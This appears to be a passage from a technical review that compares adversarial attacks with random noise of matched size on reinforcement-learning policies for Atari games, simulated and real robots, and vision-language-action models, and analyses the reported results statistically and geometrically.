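A policy can also fail to correct its errors because its training data doesn't show how. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) studied robot policies trained to imitate expert demonstrations. When the policy reacted to each new observation, deviations clearly shrank at only a few of the moments tested. In one setting, they did so at 3 to 88 moments per task, compared with hundreds where they did not. The paper points out that expert demonstrations contain little information about how to recover from a deviation, and suggests training on perturbed states paired with corrective actions.

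Even a loop that corrects every error can be vulnerable to a persistent attack. At a = 0.99, the scalar loop has a Lyapunov exponent of −0.01, so any single error dies away, but a push of s at every step eventually moves the joint by 100 times s.

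## Measured comparisons on policies that see images

An experimenter can measure how much harm comes from aiming a perturbation by giving the same policy random noise and an attack of the same size, then comparing the scores. In the first experiments on Atari policies, Huang and colleagues trained policies for four games with three methods (DQN, TRPO and A3C). The fast gradient sign method with an l-infinity bound of 0.001 often cut the score by half or more, and DQN policies were the most vulnerable. The experiments did not test random noise, so they do not show how much of the damage came from the direction of the perturbation.

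### Noise and gradient steps on Pong

*Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) compared adversarial perturbations with random noise on a strong Pong player trained with A3C, which trains a policy to output action probabilities. Each observation was a single greyscale frame of 42 × 42 pixels, or 1,764 numbers. Kos and Song perturbed every frame, either with the fast gradient sign method at a budget of 0.001 or 0.005, or with noise drawn uniformly between 0 and β, where β was 0.02 or 0.05. Noise had little effect at β = 0.02 and severely reduced the score at 0.05, while the gradient attack succeeded at a budget of 0.001. In their introduction, they describe the attack as an order of magnitude more effective than noise.

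These budgets differ, so the experiment compares how much of each perturbation it takes to do harm. Noise drawn between 0 and β has a root-mean-square size of β/√3. The noise that did little harm was therefore more than 11 times as long as an attack that worked, and the noise that did severe harm was 29 times as long. The ratio between the smallest harmful noise and the smallest harmful attack is thus at least 11, and may be higher if the attack also works below 0.001. If the decision boundary were flat, a random perturbation would typically need to be √1,764 = 42 times as long as the smallest harmful attack.

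Every entry of the noise was positive, which makes the comparison less clean. The noise brightens the whole frame by β/2 on average, and this constant shift accounts for three quarters of the noise's squared length. The argument for random directions applies only to the remaining quarter. Compared with zero-mean noise of the same length, a policy would tolerate this noise better if it ignores overall brightness and less well if it is sensitive to it.

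Kos and Song also varied the timing of the perturbations. Perturbing only every tenth frame did little damage. But computing a perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the next nine did as much damage as computing a new one for every frame, so a direction that was harmful for one frame evidently stayed harmful for the next few. Their value-based timing, with a threshold of 1.4, used about 120 perturbations per episode and did much more harm than 125 evenly spaced ones.

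Kos and Song then retrained the policy with perturbations on every frame, using either noise (β = 0.05 or 0.1) or gradient attacks (0.001 or 0.005), and tested it against gradient attacks of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. Both kinds of retraining made the policy more resistant if the training perturbations were large enough. Retraining on attacks seemed to work better, and it also protected the policy against attacks much larger or smaller than those used in training. The tests covered one game and one attack method. Kos and Song call the results preliminary and warn that slower attacks based on optimisation might still succeed.

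To see how retraining changed the decision boundaries, they mapped the policy's actions on a plane through one frame, with one axis along the attack and the other along a random perpendicular direction. The map was a patchwork of small regions, quite unlike the nearly straight boundaries that Fawzi and colleagues drew for image classifiers, and retraining seemed to break it up further. Some of the patchwork may come from sampling, because the policy chooses its actions at random and each point shows the most common of only seven draws. If two actions have probabilities of 55 and 45 per cent, the less likely one has a 39 per cent chance of being drawn more often in seven draws.

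### Random and aimed perturbations of equal length

Sun and colleagues matched the perturbation sizes much more closely by using sign noise, which has the same size as a step of the fast gradient sign method in both norms. They tested seven DQN policies and six trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C. The table gives the scores, each averaged over 1,000 episodes, under noise, under a single gradient step away from the preferred action, and under PA-AD, the attack that learns to plan ahead.

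| Policy | Budget ε | Clean | Random signs | Gradient step | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 53 | 19 |
| DQN, Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −10 | −21 |
| DQN, RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 0 |
| DQN, Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 9 |
| DQN, Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 3,820 | 2,304 |
| DQN, Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 1,650 | 819 | 256 |
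| DQN, Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 221 | 30 | 0 |
| A2C, Breakout | 0.0005 | 356 | 355 | 86 | 44 |
| A2C, Seaquest | 0.005 | 1,752 | 1,752 | 356 | 4 |
| A2C, Pong | 0.0005 | 20 | 20 | −4 | −13 |
| A2C, Alien | 0.001 | 1,615 | 1,629 | 1,062 | 507 |
| A2C, Tutankham | 0.001 | 258 | 260 | 139 | 71 |
| A2C, RoadRunner | 0.002 | 34,367 | 35,851 | 9,198 | 2,773 |

Random signs changed the average score by less than 5 per cent for 12 of the 13 policies. PA-AD lowered every score by at least 68 per cent, and the single gradient step lowered every score by at least a third. PA-AD also computed its perturbations with single gradient steps, so the length of the perturbations does not explain the difference between these three columns.

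The budgets differ between rows, so the table cannot be used to rank the games or the training methods. For example, the A2C policy for Seaquest was tested with a budget ten times as large as the DQN's.

Most of these perturbations are also too small for an ordinary image file to store. On a 256-level grey scale, half a step is about 0.00196, and 11 of the 13 budgets are below that. If the clean frame uses only those grey levels, rounding the perturbed frame to the nearest level restores the clean frame exactly. An adversary would have to change the pixel values after the last rounding and before they reach the network. Rounding would also remove the random-sign perturbations, so it limits the practical threat but doesn't affect the comparison between adversarial and random perturbations.

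### When random noise lowers the score

The DQN for Seaquest lost an average of 2,473 points, or 23 per cent of its score, under random signs. The standard deviations were 2,716 points without noise and 2,962 with it, so the two sets of episodes overlap heavily and a single episode would show little. Averages over 1,000 episodes are much more precise. The loss is about 19 times the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between two such averages.

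That calculation assumes that the episodes are independent. A DQN that always takes its top-scoring action may play nearly the same episode many times, because Atari games have little built-in randomness. Even if only 30 of the 1,000 episodes were effectively independent, the Seaquest difference would still exceed three standard errors. The noise almost certainly lowered this policy's score, although the gradient step lowered it by nearly three times as many points.

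The smaller changes are less certain. The DQN for RoadRunner lost 3 per cent, which is about six standard errors if measured over 1,000 independent episodes but only about one if measured over 30. The A2C policy for the same game gained 4 per cent under noise, so a loss of this size is weak evidence of harm.

Random noise caused larger losses in experiments by Qiaoben and colleagues, who used larger budgets. They limited the l2 norm and multiplied their gradient steps by √n, so their ε corresponds to a root-mean-square change per pixel. The last column of the next table gives the lowest average score under any attack they tried.

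| Policy | Budget ε | Clean | Random noise | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Qbert | 0.007 | 9,402 | 7,380 | 14 |
| DQN, Pong | 0.004 | 20.5 | 19.9 | −21 |
| DQN, Space Invaders | 0.012 | 509 | 217 | 0 |
| DQN, BeamRider | 0.014 | 2,252 | 976 | 7 |
| A2C, Qbert | 0.006 | 13,564 | 14,394 | 47 |
| A2C, Pong | 0.008 | 21 | 21 | −21 |
| A2C, Space Invaders | 0.014 | 634 | 459 | 27 |
| A2C, BeamRider | 0.014 | 15,222 | 14,939 | 188 |
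| PPO, Qbert | 0.002 | 16,999 | 16,275 | 127 |
| PPO, Pong | 0.001 | 20.6 | 20.7 | −21 |
| PPO, Space Invaders | 0.014 | 952 | 769 | 166 |
| PPO, BeamRider | 0.008 | 1,873 | 1,788 | 365 |

Each figure is an average of five episodes. The A2C policy's drop from 634 to 459 in Space Invaders is about two standard errors, and with so few episodes a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in twelve. The DQN's losses are more convincing because it lost 57 per cent of its score in both Space Invaders and BeamRider, and both drops exceed four standard errors. All three Space Invaders policies scored lower under noise, so chance is a poor explanation for the pattern, even though the A2C and PPO results are weak individually. The A2C policy's gain in Qbert is less than one standard error.

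Qiaoben and colleagues do not say how they drew the noise. If the noise did not use the whole budget, it was shorter than the attacks, and full-length noise might have done more harm. Their comparison is therefore less well matched than Sun and colleagues', although a moderate difference in length would hardly explain a drop from 14,394 to 47.

Differences in score can also hide how much more sensitive a policy is to the adversarial direction than to random ones. In Space Invaders, noise lowered the DQN's score from 509 to 217, so even an attack that reduced it to zero would do only 1.7 times as much damage. A larger perturbation budget would push both scores towards zero and make noise and attack look equally harmful, even if the policy remained far more sensitive in one direction than in others.

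Comparing the budgets that cause similar losses, as in the Kos and Song experiment, avoids this problem. We can make a rough comparison for Pong by combining the two tables. The DQN of Qiaoben and colleagues still scored 19.9 under noise of 0.004, while PA-AD beat another DQN completely at 0.0002, a budget 20 times smaller. The two policies came from different training runs, and the noise may have been smaller than its budget allowed. Still, together with the ratio of at least 11 from Kos and Song, this suggests that noise in Pong has to be at least ten times as long as a successful attack to cause a similar loss. We don't know how far above ten the ratio is, or whether it reaches the 168 expected of a flat boundary with 28,224 inputs.

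### Why weak attacks hide the difference

The measured gap between random and adversarial perturbations depends on the choice of attack as well as the choice of noise. In Boxing, the DQN scored 95 under both random signs and the maximal action difference attack, but PA-AD lowered its score to 19 with the same budget. Testing only the maximal action difference attack could suggest that aiming the perturbation makes no difference.

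None of the simpler attacks was the strongest in every game. Sun and colleagues also tested the attack that aims at the action with the lowest Q-value. In RoadRunner it lowered the DQN's score to 5,765, compared with 17,012 for the single gradient step. In Boxing it left the score at 88, while the gradient step lowered it to 53. A stronger attack might lower any of these scores further, so apart from chance variation, each gap in these tables is a lower bound on the policy's worst-case loss.

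Random noise can do more harm than some gradient attacks. One example is a DQN for RoadRunner trained with RADIAL, a method that adds a penalty for worst-case changes to the input. Its clean score was 39,102 over 50 episodes. At a budget of three grey levels (3/255), random signs lowered the score to 23,766, while two gradient attacks left it at 35,598 and 39,866. PA-AD lowered it to 1,366, so testing with only those two gradient attacks would have greatly understated the harm that adversarial perturbations can do.

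A second RoadRunner policy, trained with the same penalty but using A3C, showed no clear difference between random and adversarial perturbations at this budget. It scored 30,854 without a perturbation, 30,690 under random signs and 29,768 under PA-AD. The standard deviations were about 6,000 to 7,000 over 50 episodes, so chance could easily explain these differences. The policy may really be resistant to perturbations of this size, or a stronger attack may exist that would lower its score.

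Attack rankings also change between experiments. In 2026, He and colleagues tested attacks on a DQN playing Breakout. It scored 356 without an attack, 34 under the fast gradient sign method, 46 under PA-AD and 6.6 under their transformer-based attack. PA-AD was therefore weaker than the fast gradient sign method, which takes only a single gradient step, but Sun and colleagues had found PA-AD stronger against their A2C policy for Breakout. Differences in the policies, budgets or implementations could explain the reversal.

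The main comparison in that 2026 work has no random-noise condition, so it provides newer figures for the strength of the attacks but not for the gap between attack and noise. The benchmark library *RoAd-RL*, also from 2026, includes three gradient attacks. It uses Gaussian noise as a defence and mentions random noise perturbations only as something users could add. The closely matched figures for Atari therefore still come mainly from Sun and colleagues' 2021 experiments.

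### Robot policies that take images and instructions

Many newer robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and output movements for a robot arm. Adversarial changes to the scene can make them fail. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), an 18 × 18 cm printed patch placed in view of a real robot's camera lowered the success rate from 72 to 12 per cent on one task and from 58 to 8 per cent on another, with 50 trials in each condition.

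*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) placed a smaller object, a textured sphere 3 cm wide, in the scene and tested two models, RDT and Pi0, on 13 manipulation tasks. The sphere reduced average success by 31.2 to 39.9 per cent. In a harder setting with distracting objects and changes in lighting, success under attack fell to about 2 per cent for both models, though the setting itself may account for part of the drop.

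A patch or sphere can change the pixels it covers by any amount and leaves the rest of the image nearly untouched, so it does not fit the kind of perturbation budget used for Atari. The natural random comparison would be an object of the same size, in the same place, with a random texture. Without it, one cannot separate the effect of the computed texture from that of putting an unfamiliar object in front of the robot.

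Comparing adversarial with random perturbations matters because vision-language-action models often fail under random ones too. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) tested one such model on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Average failure rates were 48.46 per cent under Gaussian noise, 83.3 per cent under speckle noise, which scales with pixel brightness, and 84.87 per cent under salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. An adversarial patch on the robot's arm caused failure in every trial.

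The paper calls the model surprisingly robust to Gaussian noise, but the model still failed nearly half the time, whereas noise was harmless in most Atari tests. The paper attributes the greater harm from the other two kinds of noise to their sharp local changes in brightness. The size of the noise could also explain the difference. Turning 1 per cent of the pixels in a mid-grey image black or white gives a root-mean-square change of 0.05, 250 times the budget that defeated the Pong DQN. Testing the paper's explanation would require comparing different kinds of noise at the same root-mean-square size.

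Noise also caused failures on a real robot in *RobustVLA* (2025). All the models succeeded in every trial without perturbations, but image noise could prevent the ordinary ones from identifying the object to pick up. More training demonstrations helped, but with diminishing gains. The success rate of π0 in the robustness test rose from 37.5 per cent with 25 demonstrations to 60 per cent with 50 and 65 per cent with 100. A version with additional robustness training reached 92.5 per cent with 25 demonstrations.

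Changes that would hardly trouble a person can do even more harm than noise. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven aspects of the tasks, including camera angle, lighting, background and sensor noise. Modest changes lowered success from 95 per cent to below 30 per cent, and the models were especially sensitive to the camera angle and the robot's starting position. Of these two, only the camera angle is an observation perturbation, because a new starting position changes the true state. A new camera angle shifts the whole image in a structured way that random pixel noise almost never produces.

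The argument about random directions applies to perturbations of equal length, not to structured changes such as a new camera angle, so these results do not contradict it. The results show that both adversarial and non-adversarial changes can make vision-language-action models fail. But the changes differ too much in size and kind to show how much more harmful a change is when it is chosen adversarially.

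*Diffusion Policy Attacker* (2024) compares random and adversarial perturbations of more closely matched size on diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a sequence of robot actions. The random perturbation is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, added to the camera images and clipped to between −0.03 and 0.03. The adversarial perturbation is computed with 50 steps of projected gradient descent under the same l-infinity limit. Clipping leaves the noise with a root-mean-square size of about 0.022, so an attack that moves every pixel to its limit has a 39 per cent larger l2 norm. Randomly changing each pixel by either +0.03 or −0.03 would remove this difference.

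## Measured comparisons on simulated robots with fewer inputs

Policies for simulated robots have far fewer inputs than Atari policies, so they are a useful test of the geometric argument. With 11 or 17 inputs, a random direction often has a large component along a harmful direction, so noise should do a good part of the damage that an attack of the same size does. With 111 inputs, the gap between noise and attack should be wider.

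### Four robots in MuJoCo

Sun and colleagues tested PPO policies for four robots. They measured each policy's average reward over 50 episodes, first on clean observations and then under noise and several attacks with the same l-infinity budget. One of these, the maximal action difference attack, changes the action as much as it can at each step without planning ahead. The strongest attack was SA-RL for HalfCheetah and PA-AD for the other three robots.

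| Robot | Inputs | Budget ε | Clean | Random noise | Maximal action difference | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 160 |
| Walker | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | −660 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | −2,580 |

The next table compares the losses. Its last two columns divide the reward lost under an attack by the reward lost under noise.

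| Robot | Loss under noise | Maximal action difference ÷ noise | Strongest attack ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 34% | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Walker | 33% | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 23% | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Ant | 7.5% | 9.2 | 19 |

Noise clearly harmed the three robots with the fewest inputs, whose losses all exceed seven standard errors. Ant's loss is only about 2.4 standard errors, so the true loss could be anywhere from 1 to 14 per cent. Its ratio of 19 is therefore also uncertain, and could be as low as 11 or above 100. Even 11 is more than twice any other robot's ratio.

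On Walker, the maximal action difference attack did not do measurably more harm than random noise. The difference was 138 points, about half a standard error. PA-AD, with the same budget, lowered the score by another 2,000 points. Most of the advantage of adversarial perturbations over noise on this robot therefore came from choosing which wrong action to cause, and when, rather than from changing the action as much as possible.

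### What the geometry predicts here

The geometric argument predicts the ratios better than it predicts the loss under noise. For weight vectors of a given length, adding inputs does not reduce the effect of noise under an l-infinity budget, but it can increase the effect of an aligned perturbation. The ratio should therefore grow with n, as it roughly does in the table. Ant's small loss under noise needs an additional explanation, such as a gait that tolerates errors.

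With 111 inputs, the worst direction can move the action at most 10.5 times as far as a typical random direction of equal length. The loss ratio can still reach 19 because reward need not fall in proportion to the error in the action. If a policy is close to the best it can do, small errors reduce reward very little, and the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. We can then square the earlier limits of √(n/k) and √n, where k is the number of action dimensions, so the loss ratio for Ant should lie between 14 and 111.

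The squared limits for HalfCheetah, which has 6 action dimensions, are 2.8 and 17, so its ratio of 4.8 also falls between them. But the ranges are wide, and the approximation holds only for small errors, not for ones that make a robot fall over or run backwards. The attacks also had an advantage over random noise because they could push in a consistent direction over many steps, and their perturbations may have been longer. If the noise was uniform in the box, as in the 2021 tests by Zhang and colleagues that these budgets come from, an attack at a corner of the box was 1.73 times as long as the noise.

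Hopper and Walker have lower ratios than the squared limits allow, probably because their episodes end when the robot falls, which leaves little room for the reward to drop below zero. Noise lowers Hopper's reward by 1,066 points, so an attack that removed its entire reward of 3,167 would give a ratio of only 3.0. The equivalent figure for Walker is 3.1. HalfCheetah and Ant can earn large negative rewards, so their ratios can be higher. Part of the apparent effect of dimension may therefore come from how the tasks award points.

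### Why four robots do not settle it

How much each robot loses under noise may depend on its stability rather than its number of inputs. Hopper balances on one leg and Walker on two, while Ant has four legs and HalfCheetah's episodes do not end when it tips over. A robot that is hard to topple would lose little under noise, however many inputs it had.

Walker and HalfCheetah both have 17 inputs, but HalfCheetah lost a smaller share of its reward even with a budget three times as large, which shows how much the task matters. Ant's budget was as large as HalfCheetah's, so a smaller budget does not explain its small loss. Four robots are too few to rule out chance, however. If the number of inputs had no effect, the robot with the fewest inputs would still lose the largest share and the one with the most inputs the smallest share about one time in twelve.

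A policy may also use fewer inputs than it receives. In the 111-input version of Ant, 84 of the inputs are contact forces. A policy that uses them little effectively has 27 inputs, which lowers the upper limit on the action ratio from 10.5 to 5.2. The standard deviations in these tests measure differences between episodes, so they do not show how much the results would change if the robot were trained again.

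A controlled test would keep the robot and task fixed and change only the number of inputs, for example by giving HalfCheetah m copies of each sensor and retraining the policy. If the new policy spreads each original weight evenly over the m copies, independent noise partly averages out, and its effect on the action shrinks by a factor of √m. An aligned attack with the same l-infinity bound pushes all the copies the same way, so its effect stays the same. With four copies of each sensor (68 inputs), noise should move the action half as far, and the ratio of the attack's effect to the noise's effect should double. If the policy relies on only one copy of each sensor, neither effect should change, so the experimenter would also have to measure the policy's gradients to see how it uses the copies.

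Such a test would need several training runs for each number of inputs, with noise and attacks of equal length. It should also vary the length to find the lengths at which noise and attacks cause the same loss, because that comparison avoids the floor in the scores. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* runs random and gradient attacks on HalfCheetah over a grid of lengths, but for a single number of inputs.

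### Two simulated quadrupeds

More recent experiments on four-legged robots found much smaller losses under noise. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested state-aware perturbations on simulated versions of two commercial robots, Aliengo and ANYmal. Each PPO policy takes 34 numbers as input, such as body height, joint angles and velocities, and controls 12 joints. An episode lasts up to four seconds, or 400 steps. The random attack adds uniform noise, while the new attack, STAR, learns which inputs matter most and concentrates the perturbation on them.

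The table gives the average reward per step over 20 episodes. The "best other attack" is a gradient method that randomly transforms the observation before each of its 20 steps.

| Robot | Budget ε | Clean | Random noise | Single gradient step | Best other attack | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliengo | 0.025 | 0.941 | 0.927 | 0.819 | 0.674 | 0.622 |
| ANYmal | 0.1 | 1.141 | 1.128 | 0.947 | 0.782 | 0.714 |

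Noise reduced Aliengo's reward by 1.5 per cent and ANYmal's by 1.1 per cent, while STAR reduced them by 34 and 37 per cent. The paper gives 45 per cent for STAR on ANYmal because it divides ANYmal's loss by Aliengo's clean reward. The loss under STAR was about 23 times the loss under noise on Aliengo and 33 times on ANYmal. With 34 inputs and 12 action dimensions, the squared limits are 2.8 and 34, so both ratios are near the top of the range. Uniform noise is also shorter than a full-budget attack, which would raise the upper limit.

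STAR was stronger than the single gradient step even though its perturbations were smaller. The gradient step moves every input by the full budget ε, while STAR multiplies ε by a factor below 1 for every input. STAR's perturbations mainly targeted the inputs for the body's orientation and the front legs, and they rose and fell periodically, perhaps in time with the robot's steps.

Falls show the damage more clearly than average reward does. Zhang and colleagues report falls as a share of control steps. For ANYmal, the share was 0.025 per cent on clean observations, 0.029 per cent under noise and 0.746 per cent under STAR, which is one fall every 134 steps, or about every 1.3 seconds. By the same measure, Aliengo was much less steady to begin with, falling about every 2.2 seconds without any perturbation. Noise hardly changed its rate of falling either.

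These results weaken the idea that the number of inputs alone determines how much reward a policy loses under noise. The two quadrupeds have fewer than a third of Ant's inputs but lost a smaller share of their reward. Their episodes lasted at most four seconds, which may have limited how far errors could build up, and their perturbation budgets may be smaller relative to the normal range of the sensors. The results support the more modest claim that a policy with a few dozen inputs can withstand noise and still be vulnerable to an attack of similar size.

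### Cars and landers

Other recent benchmarks provide less direct evidence because they do not use noise as an attack. In the driving tests by Duan and colleagues, DAPGD lowered the average reward of undefended policies by 23 per cent (from 26.0 to 20.0) when the car had to reach a goal, by 21 per cent (from 42.1 to 33.4) when it had to drive in a circle, and by 41 per cent (from 9.1 to 5.4) when it had to press buttons.

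A single gradient step reduced the reward on the circle task by only 3 per cent. Random noise might have reduced it just as much, in which case using the gradient made no difference there. Without a random baseline, we cannot tell how much of the damage in any of the three tasks came from the direction of the perturbation.

*RoAd-RL* tested the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), PGD, and JSMA on policies for a lunar lander with 8 inputs and for highway driving with 25. JSMA changes only the most influential inputs. The benchmark averages the return over attack budgets from 0 to 0.05 and divides it by the return without an attack, so a result of 1 means no loss of return. Its Gaussian-noise defence adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each input after the attack, so comparing results with and without the defence indirectly measures how noise affects the lander.

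| Lander policy and attack | Attack alone | Attack plus noise |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | 0.728 |
| DQN, PGD | 0.848 | 0.804 |
| DQN, JSMA | 0.920 | 0.813 |
| SAC, FGSM | 0.967 | 0.827 |
| SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.556 |
| SAC, JSMA | 0.802 | 0.663 |

The noise made every result worse, by between 0.03 and 0.14. With 8 inputs, its typical length is 0.028, close to the middle of the l2 budgets for the SAC policy. FGSM alone worsened that policy's result by only 0.033, and adding noise worsened it by another 0.14. A random perturbation seems to have done more harm than a poorly aimed one of similar length, which is plausible with so few inputs. But the benchmark has no results for noise alone, and noise may do more harm to a lander that an attack has already disturbed. PGD worsened the SAC policy's result by 0.41, far more than noise did in any of the six comparisons.

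Two cruder distortions, both intended as defences, did more damage than the noise. Rounding each input to one of 16 levels lowered the DQN's result under FGSM from 0.793 to 0.547. A detector that replaces suspicious observations with older ones lowered it to −2.018, meaning that the lander's return became strongly negative.

On the highway task, neither noise nor attacks had much effect. The lowest result for an undefended policy was 0.969. The PPO policy scored exactly 1.000 in all 21 combinations of attack and defence, even with heavily rounded observations. It may have been choosing the same action regardless of its input, which would make it immune to every observation perturbation but not necessarily good at driving. The results for the lander's PPO policy are also uninformative, because it had learned the task poorly and often scored higher under attack.

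### Perturbing the action instead of the observation

Disturbances can also change the action after the policy has chosen it, as when a motor delivers less force than commanded. A robot's action has only a few dimensions, so the gap between aimed and random disturbances should be smaller. Suppose that a small change δ to an action with k dimensions lowers the expected return by ⟨g, δ⟩, where g is a fixed vector. The effect in the worst direction is then √k times the typical size of the effect in a random direction. The table compares this factor with √n, the upper limit for observations, which applies to the resulting change in the action.

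| Robot | Inputs n | Action dimensions k | √n | √k | Chance that random signs match the worst ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1 in 4 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1 in 8 |
| Walker, HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 1 in 64 |
| Ant | 111 | 8 | 10.5 | 2.8 | 1 in 256 |

The last column refers to the action. Ant's action has fewer possible sign patterns than a typical episode has steps, so random disturbances will often hit the worst pattern at some point. They will not keep hitting it, so an adversary can still gain by pushing consistently. Near an optimal action, where g is close to zero, the loss depends on the square of the disturbance, and the worst direction can be up to k times as harmful as a random direction is on average.

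Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024), in *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms*, designed a comparison of observation and action disturbances on all five robots. They trained policies with PPO, TRPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC, using six random seeds and 100 test episodes per seed. Of the three gradient attacks, FGSM and PGD perturb the observation, while the third perturbs the action directly, using a gradient of the action's estimated value or of the action probabilities.

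Their black-box disturbances use no gradients and can apply to either the observation or the action. The direction follows one of four rules:

- add to each number in the direction of its sign, which makes it larger
- add against its sign, which makes it smaller
- draw one random sign per step and use it for every number
- draw a separate random sign for each number at each step

All of these strategies lowered the reward on HalfCheetah. The large budgets of 25, 50, 100 and 200 per cent make this less surprising. When the size of the disturbance depends on the size of the action, pushing against the sign of each action component cancels the command at 100 per cent and reverses it at 200 per cent, so disturbances this large can do harm without being carefully aimed.

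Only the fourth rule comes close to choosing a random direction. The third chooses between two patterns, all plus and all minus, however many numbers there are. It will do much more harm than a random direction if the robot is sensitive to a shift in all its joints at once, and much less if opposite joints cancel each other's effects. The first two rules are systematic and can push the robot the same way for many steps. A comparison of "random" observation and action disturbances therefore depends on which rule generated the disturbances.

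The size of a disturbance also has a different meaning for actions. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes two standard models. In one, a disturbed action replaces the policy's own with a fixed probability. In the other, the robot always executes a blend of the two. Suppose each action number lies between −1 and 1 and the disturbed action has a probability or weight of 0.1. Replacement can change a number by up to 2, but happens only about one step in ten, while blending can change it by at most 0.2 at every step. Both models produce the same average action, but a single reversed command may topple a robot that would easily withstand small, constant changes to its actions.

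*SAJA* (Guo, Liu and Zhou, 2025) compares random and aimed disturbances to observations and actions in simulated chases with three or six pursuers. Each pursuer observes 16 or 30 numbers and outputs 2. The random disturbances use random signs, so they are the same size as a full sign-gradient perturbation. By the geometric argument, aiming should matter more for observations than for actions, because √16 is 4 and √30 is about 5.5, while √2 is only about 1.4.

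Guo and colleagues report that attacking observations and actions together lowers the team's reward more than attacking either alone. But their observation attack evaluates the critic at the perturbed state, which also weakened Pattanaik and colleagues' method, so the measured drop in reward may understate the harm an aimed observation perturbation can do.

### An opponent who wins by falling over

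Outside a simulator, an adversary usually cannot edit a policy's inputs directly, but it can change what the policy observes by acting in the same environment. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studied this kind of attack in two-player games between simulated robots. Each robot observes its own body and the positions of its opponent's joints, so it can control part of its opponent's observation by changing its own posture.

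The victims were existing policies that had trained against earlier versions of their opponents for 680 to 1,360 million steps. Gleave and colleagues kept each victim fixed and used PPO to train an adversary against it for 20 million steps. The adversary received a reward only at the end of a game and had no access to the victim's weights. For comparison, they tested the victims against their normal opponents, opponents that took random actions, and opponents that applied no force to their joints.

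In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. The normal blocker won 47 per cent of the games. The adversarial blocker won 86 per cent without ever standing up; it fell to the ground and lay in a contorted position. Random and motionless blockers won less than 1 per cent. The runner could therefore cope with strange behaviour that had not been chosen to defeat it.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the adversary won by influencing what the runner observed. They replaced the opponent's position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical starting position. This "masked" runner beat the adversary in 99 per cent of games. It lost 78 per cent of games against the normal blocker, up from 47 per cent without masking, because it could no longer see where the blocker was.

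The random opponents are a weaker comparison than they may seem because they draw new random forces at every step. The resulting jerky movements largely cancel out, so the opponent's body passes through only a small range of postures, whereas the adversary can hold one unusual posture for a long time. Testing against opponents that each move to a random posture and hold it would better measure how rare the harmful postures are.

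The rules also affect the comparison in the other games. Random and motionless opponents won 30 to 50 per cent of penalty shoot-outs, but a motionless goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker misses. In sumo between humanoid robots, the same opponents won less than 1 per cent of games, but a robot that falls over loses immediately, so a limp opponent would lose to almost any victim. The adversary, which also had to stay upright, learned to kneel in the centre of the ring, and one victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary won 62 and 45 per cent of games, less often than the best normal opponents.

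Gleave and colleagues also tested whether the number of dimensions matters by comparing sumo between humanoids with sumo between four-legged Ant robots. The humanoid has more joints, so a humanoid adversary can manipulate more of the numbers its victim observes. The humanoid victims were substantially more vulnerable. This fits the geometric argument, since more controllable inputs give an adversary more directions to search and make a random opponent less likely to find a harmful one.

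But the two bodies also differ in how easily they fall. A humanoid that reacts badly to an odd posture may lose its balance, while an Ant that makes the same mistake still has four legs to support it. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, the robot with the most inputs was the steady Ant, so poor balance cannot explain why the strongest attack did so much damage there. In sumo, the humanoid has more inputs and is also less steady. Either difference could explain the result, and the experiment cannot separate them with only two kinds of body. A better test would keep the humanoid and mask different numbers of its opponent's joints.

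### Random trials and directed search

A tester can also vary the starting conditions instead of the observations. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents a software tool for testing policies and explains two approaches using the example of a spacecraft landing. Random testing draws starting values, such as altitude and fuel, without regard to earlier results. Search-based testing uses the results of earlier landings to choose the next conditions, with methods such as genetic algorithms.

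The difference matters most when a failure requires several unlucky conditions at once. Suppose the spacecraft crashes only if its altitude is in the highest tenth of the range, its fuel in the lowest tenth, and its tilt in the most extreme tenth. Random trials produce this combination once in 1,000 landings on average. A test of 1,000 landings has a 37 per cent chance of missing it, and a 95 per cent chance of finding it requires about 3,000 landings. Each additional one-in-ten condition multiplies the number of landings needed by ten.

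A search for failures can be much faster if it can measure how close each trial came to one. For example, the fuel left at touchdown may fall steadily as the starting altitude rises, so the search can improve one condition at a time. If every landing looks equally safe until all three conditions are met, the search does no better than random trials. Similarly, training an adversarial opponent depends on it winning at least some games early on.

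Random trials can also be used to estimate how often a policy crashes. If 3,000 random landings produce no crash, the crash rate under those starting conditions is probably below about one in 1,000. A search that finds a crash proves that one is possible but does not show how often it would happen in normal use.

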